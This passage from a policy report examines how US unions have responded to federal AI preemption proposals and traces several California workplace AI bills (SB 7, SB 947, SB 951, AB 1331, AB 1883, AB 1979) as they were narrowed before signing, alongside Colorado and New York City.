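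The signers had a stronger argument about the cost of litigation. AI companies could claim in court that almost any state AI law regulates development, and a state attorney general with a small budget might decide not to fight them. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win", the signers wrote. The risk of this is greatest for laws aimed at vendors. A state suing an ordinary employer for dismissing someone without a required human review would face a much weaker preemption defense.

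For some unions, laws on AI development also function as labor laws. The Writers Guild of America West, which signed the June letter, represents writers whose scripts are useful as training data. AB 2013 could help them learn what kinds of material a company used, though it requires only high-level summaries. The draft's assurance about "labor and workplace protections" would not protect AB 2013 from preemption.

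Some people who wanted Congress to act also criticized the clause. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its "sweeping" preemption made it more harmful than helpful as written.

The unions therefore had little reason to fear for existing workplace laws, but they rejected the draft for other reasons. It would have taken away state power over AI developers, which many unions wanted to keep. It also lacked the floor they had requested in April, so workers in states without rules on hiring software, monitoring or automated dismissal would have gained none. The AFL-CIO's Shuler had complained of a general lack of political will, saying "We have so much potential with legislation, but no one has the will," according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's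 next big battleground*.

### The sponsors' reply and employers' support

The sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, had argued in a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". In a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Trahan said the draft "protects workers". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that 50 different state laws would leave the country behind China. Trahan's office added that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the issue.

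The argument for a single standard is stronger for AI development than for AI use, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, whereas an employer can add a human review in the states that require one. If the aim is to avoid conflicting demands on developers, the sponsors drew the line between the two in roughly the right place. But the June signers replied that states had deliberately harmonized their laws, and the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar. That similarity makes preemption less urgent, and it means developers would lose little if Congress adopted a common standard and let states add to it.

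SHRM, an association of human resources professionals with nearly 340,000 members, welcomed the draft and a separate bill on AI governance on June 5. It liked the plans for workforce research, training and federal standards, and said they fit its vision of a "nationally consistent, workplace-centered approach". Its statement did not mention preemption. A week later, SHRM described the statement as support for the draft and linked it to the national framework for workplace AI it had proposed in May.

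The draft would not have produced the consistency that SHRM wanted, because section 121 left state rules on hiring software in place. An employer in several states would still have had to follow each state's rules. Making them uniform would require another law, which could set either a floor or a ceiling. Unions had reason to worry about a ceiling, though SHRM's statement did not call for one.

### Where labor is divided

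Unions disagree much more about the growth of the AI industry than about state workplace laws. In *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) describes data centers as a lifeline for construction workers. Spending on building them hit a record $6.5 billion in July 2026, while other private nonresidential construction had been shrinking. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, reached a partnership with OpenAI in March and a labor agreement for a data center campus in Michigan in April. Construction unions have fought state and national proposals to pause or slow data center projects.

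Other unions want labor to oppose data center construction. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, argued in September that unions should unite against data centers because of the technology the centers support. Mills Rodrigo thinks these divisions have stopped labor from leading the popular opposition to data centers.

The AFT also works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI, and Weingarten does not support a national moratorium on data centers. She still rejected the June draft. She has also called for AI safety to "be the priority", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*.

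This is consistent with the unions' position on workplace laws, since an electrician can want a data center built and also want a human to decide whether she keeps her job. But data centers have also led to a separate preemption dispute. On November 19, the Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up permits and make data centers pay more of their electricity costs (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). AI Now Institute objects that the bill would preempt the few powers that state, local and tribal authorities have over the industry (*AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026). Construction unions that oppose local limits on data centers have less reason to defend those powers, but this dispute concerns buildings and power lines rather than employment.

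SAG-AFTRA's support for the NO FAKES Act is a better test of whether unions object to preemption itself. The bill would create a federal right to control digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the latest version as H.R. 8915 and S. 4561. The 2025 version would have preempted state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs. It exempted state laws that existed on January 2, 2025, and state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would therefore have survived, but states could not have passed new laws giving performers stronger rights over replicas in films or songs.

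That is a partial ceiling on state law, which is in some tension with the demand for a federal floor. SAG-AFTRA, which had signed the June 2025 letter against the moratorium, was willing to accept limits on future state laws in exchange for a federal right that its members could enforce. Its support weakens any claim that labor opposes preemption on principle, but not the objection to the moratorium or the June draft, since neither offered workers a comparable right against software used to screen, monitor or fire them.

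### Federal bills after the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan turned only part of their June draft into a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they and other members introduced on July 23. The bill covers audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk. Its sponsors presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the text for one part of the draft. The layoff notices were in a separate part on the workforce.

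In September, a Senate draft again proposed to override state AI laws, but no vote on AI regulation was near, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*.

By December 4, the leading proposals had moved toward a federal minimum that states could exceed. "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers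 liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties.

None of the three had become law. All of them regulate frontier AI, so even if one passed, a worker's right to be told about hiring software, or to have a person review a dismissal, would still depend mainly on her state.

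## Which state bills have unions backed, and what became of them?

In July 2025, the month the Senate struck the moratorium, the AFL-CIO formed a task force of its state federations, led by Lorena Gonzalez of California and Chrissy Lynch of Massachusetts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the group planned to help unions bargain over AI and to write model bills that any legislature could adapt, drawing on laws and proposals in states including California and Massachusetts. Some early efforts were modest, such as a bill supported by the Oregon Nurses Association, and passed that year, to stop AI systems from using the title "nurse".

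In October 2025, the AFL-CIO published its first principles on AI, the Workers First Initiative, to guide legislators and employers. They include stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work and more transparency. The principles are broad and leave the hard choices to whoever drafts the bills. The unions' main test came in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed five union-backed AI bills on September 30, 2026. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, described the outcome as largely a win for labor. That is fair judging by the number of bills signed, but legislators had substantially cut all five before they reached Newsom.

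### The veto of SB 7

California's first attempt was SB 7, by state senator Jerry McNerney. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, which in California means it proposed the bill and campaigned for it. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 17 and the Senate passed it 28 to 9 in September 2025, according to the California Senate's *SB 7*.

The bill covered hiring, discipline and dismissal. Ballard Spahr's *California Governor Vetoes Employment Automated Decision Systems Bill* explains that it would have required human oversight of certain decisions made solely by software and given employees and contractors access to the data used. Employers would also have had to tell workers and job applicants about the software. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2025), a business coalition objected that the bill regulated "even low-risk applications" and that any misstep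 would bring costly penalties.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. He agreed that unregulated software could harm workers, but objected that the bill would require notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed its ban on using customer ratings as the main input, because ratings can help an employer reward good work. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) adds that Newsom expected forthcoming state privacy regulations to address part of the problem.

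The complaint about notices was partly valid, since a shop could have had to give notice for harmless software. But the notice to applicants was also the part of SB 7 that addressed a problem in the Workday lawsuit, where people struggle to find out whether software scored them. A narrower rule, requiring notice only for tools that reject applicants, would have met the objection and kept that benefit.

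### What SB 947 requires before a firing

McNerney followed SB 7 with SB 947 in 2026, leaving out the earlier bill's advance notices and notices to applicants. By June, the new bill had also dropped the ban on relying mainly on customer ratings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing, called the bill significantly narrower than SB 7. The Chamber and its allies replied that it undid many amendments they had won the year before. SHRM joined the opposition the same month it welcomed the Great American AI Act.

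Legislators then made further cuts:

| Subject | Version of June 16, 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Predictions of workers' behavior | Ban on making them for use in job decisions | No general ban |
| Human check on a firing | An independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the software's own data |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of up to 12 months of data | A description of the data |
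| Identity of the software | Vendor and product name on request | No duty to disclose |

The first cut matters most to ride-hailing drivers who work as contractors. The June version of the bill would have required a human investigation before a company "deactivated" a driver based on software. Uber and Lyft had both opposed the bill.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on July 1, 2027, and covers public and private employers. Employers may not rely *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a human corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

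Suppose warehouse software recommends firing a packer because her scanning rate fell below a target. The law lets a manager check the recommendation against performance reviews, her work, interviews with witnesses or the data that produced it. If a faulty scanner missed some of her packages, the scan records would contain the same error, and a hurried manager who relied on them could confirm the recommendation. The June version required an investigation, which would have given the manager more reason to ask the packer what happened.

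When the employer tells her she is fired, it must also give her a written notice disclosing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result, and naming someone she can contact. She can then request a description of her own data that the system used. She therefore gets a human review and at least part of an explanation, which federal law generally does not give her.

The law does not define "primarily", so an employer could argue that a supervisor's opinion counted for more than the software and avoid both the corroboration and notice requirements. Legislators partly closed this gap by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that software was used in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. This provision is strong, but a worker who receives no notice may never learn that the employer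 used software.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a court can award punitive damages and legal fees. The text does not give workers an express right to sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that fired 300 people without a human check would owe $150,000 if each firing counted as one violation. Amazon reportedly dismissed about that many people for low productivity in Baltimore. For a large company, punitive damages are the greater deterrent.

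It is unclear how many employers will have to change their practices. The bill's supporters cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and terminations, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. If those figures are right, about 12% of managers let AI decide alone, though not necessarily about firing. The corroboration rule could affect many more.

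SB 947 does not cover hiring, where the evidence of harm is strongest, except by forbidding the use of software to violate existing employment and civil rights laws. It also does little about pay and scheduling. The June analysis described a company whose cameras penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost some of them a bonus. Such a driver could use SB 947 only by persuading the Labor Commissioner or a court that losing the bonus was discipline.

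Another omission concerns union organizing. The same analysis described a product that rates groups of workers or locations for their "vulnerability" to a union drive. The signed law forbids employers from using software to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. Because the employer must apparently do both to violate the law, a prediction alone is probably legal under it.

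Two provisions of SB 947 resemble what unions have asked of Congress. The first makes the law's protections for employees a minimum that California's cities and counties may exceed. The second lets unions waive the law in a contract, but only if the waiver is explicit and the contract itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

Newsom's specific objections to SB 7 no longer applied to the signed law, which even lists online customer reviews among the evidence that may corroborate a firing. Politics may also have helped. Earlier in 2026, the AFL-CIO's Shuler joined labor leaders from five states in Sacramento to warn that candidates who wanted workers' support must back AI rules, according to AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. Newsom leaves office in January and has not ruled out running for president. Newsom himself said, "We have to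 do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership" (ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)).

### Layoff notices that mention AI

SB 951, by state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, originally aimed to slow layoffs caused by automation. Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026) describes a March version that required employers to give 90 days' notice and barred them from discharging the affected workers during that period. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm for employers, noted that the bill would have applied once automation eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less.

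By July, the bill's notice period had fallen to 60 days and its threshold had risen to 50 workers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). Displaced workers at larger employers would still have had the first right to bid for other jobs there. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Local governments objected that the bidding right conflicted with civil service rules. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, asked why a layoff due to AI should carry duties that a layoff of the same size for economic reasons does not.

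That is a good objection to the bidding right, because people who lose their jobs need new ones whatever the cause. It is a weaker objection to disclosure, because the state cannot measure AI's effect on jobs without asking about it. According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the final law kept the disclosure and dropped the bidding right. It applies when an establishment that must already give a state layoff notice cuts jobs "in whole or in substantial part" because of AI or other automation. The notice must give the number, type and location of the jobs, the tasks to be automated and the kind of technology. Instead of requiring reports on hiring freezes, the legislature ordered a study of AI and hiring by January 1, 2028.

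Employers may seldom admit in legal notices that AI caused a layoff. New York began asking employers about AI in 2025, and the Leadership Group pointed out that they had filed more than 160 mass layoff notices without attributing any solely to AI. The Assembly committee responded by extending California's test from layoffs caused "in whole" by AI to those caused in substantial part. In public announcements, however, employers attributed 54,836 layoffs nationwide to AI in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In a Resume.org survey of hiring managers, 59% admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Employers can therefore gain from crediting AI in public but have little reason to do so in a legal notice, so public announcements may overstate AI's role and California's notices may understate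 it.

Newsom had ordered a review of the state's layoff law in May, and the Chamber wanted legislators to wait for it. But the signed version only adds a few facts to an existing form and would be easy to amend after the review.

### Bathrooms, emotions and clinical judgment

The 2025 version of AB 1331 would have restricted surveillance in bathrooms, locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. The signed law, set out in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), covers only bathrooms. California already barred employers from making audio or video recordings of employees in restrooms, so the new law mainly adds restrictions on other methods, such as location tracking. Employees may usually leave tracking devices outside the bathroom.

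The law may only partly address one of the AFL-CIO's complaints to Congress, about warehouse workers being monitored in bathrooms. An employer may still check its devices for a worker's "one-time entry and exit", which appears to let it record how long the worker was in the bathroom. Workers under a productivity quota may fear this most. The 2025 version had expressly barred collecting data on how often workers used these areas.

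AB 1883 was also narrowed. The May 2026 version, in California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), would have restricted inferences from a person's gait and from facial recognition. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bans only two uses of AI surveillance tools by employers: inferring or predicting employees' emotional states, and collecting neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). It lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety" but doesn't make clear whether they may use a camera to detect an angry or distressed driver. An amendment in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed workers' right to sue, according to California Hospital Association's *AB 1883*. As under AB 1331, violations carry a penalty of up to $500.

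The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, which in March would have banned AI from any activity that required a licensed professional's judgment (Assembly Committee on Health, *AB 1979*, 2026). By late April, the bill instead would have forbidden clinical decisions based *solely* on software (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). A July amendment replaced that ban with a duty on hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that professionals can still exercise independent judgment (later analysis by the Medical Board of California). That duty would help a nurse who disagrees with an algorithm more than no rule would, but a hospital could comply even if some decisions still followed the software.

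Unions also won laws that month against replacing people. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that bans replacing California State University faculty with AI and another that requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. These laws protect jobs more directly than SB 947 does, but they are also more open to the objection that limiting labor-saving technology slows wage growth.

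### Massachusetts, Colorado and New York City

Lynch responded to the California signings by saying it was "time for Massachusetts to act". In August 2025, the Teamsters' bill to keep a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles was before the state legislature's transportation committee. Its backers cite road safety as well as jobs, and a local union president accused the robotaxi company Waymo of seeking trillions of dollars "by eliminating jobs".

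Colorado legislators postponed the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect, so there is no evidence on whether its requirements would have reduced discrimination.

New York City has the longest record, having enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers to publish a summary of each yearly bias audit and to notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the rule.

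The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City had received two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. An agency that relies on complaints will receive few from applicants who do not know that software rejected them.

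SB 947 could run into the same problem, since California employers will decide for themselves whether they relied "primarily" on software. Its burden of proof should help, and a dismissed employee knows more about her employer than a rejected applicant does. But there can be no results before July 2027. Illinois' HB 3773 took effect only in January 2026, so it is also too new to judge. SB 951 and California's two surveillance laws set no later starting date, so they should take effect on January 1, 2027. The layoff notices may provide the first evidence, because the state must publish quarterly summaries of job losses employers attribute to automation.
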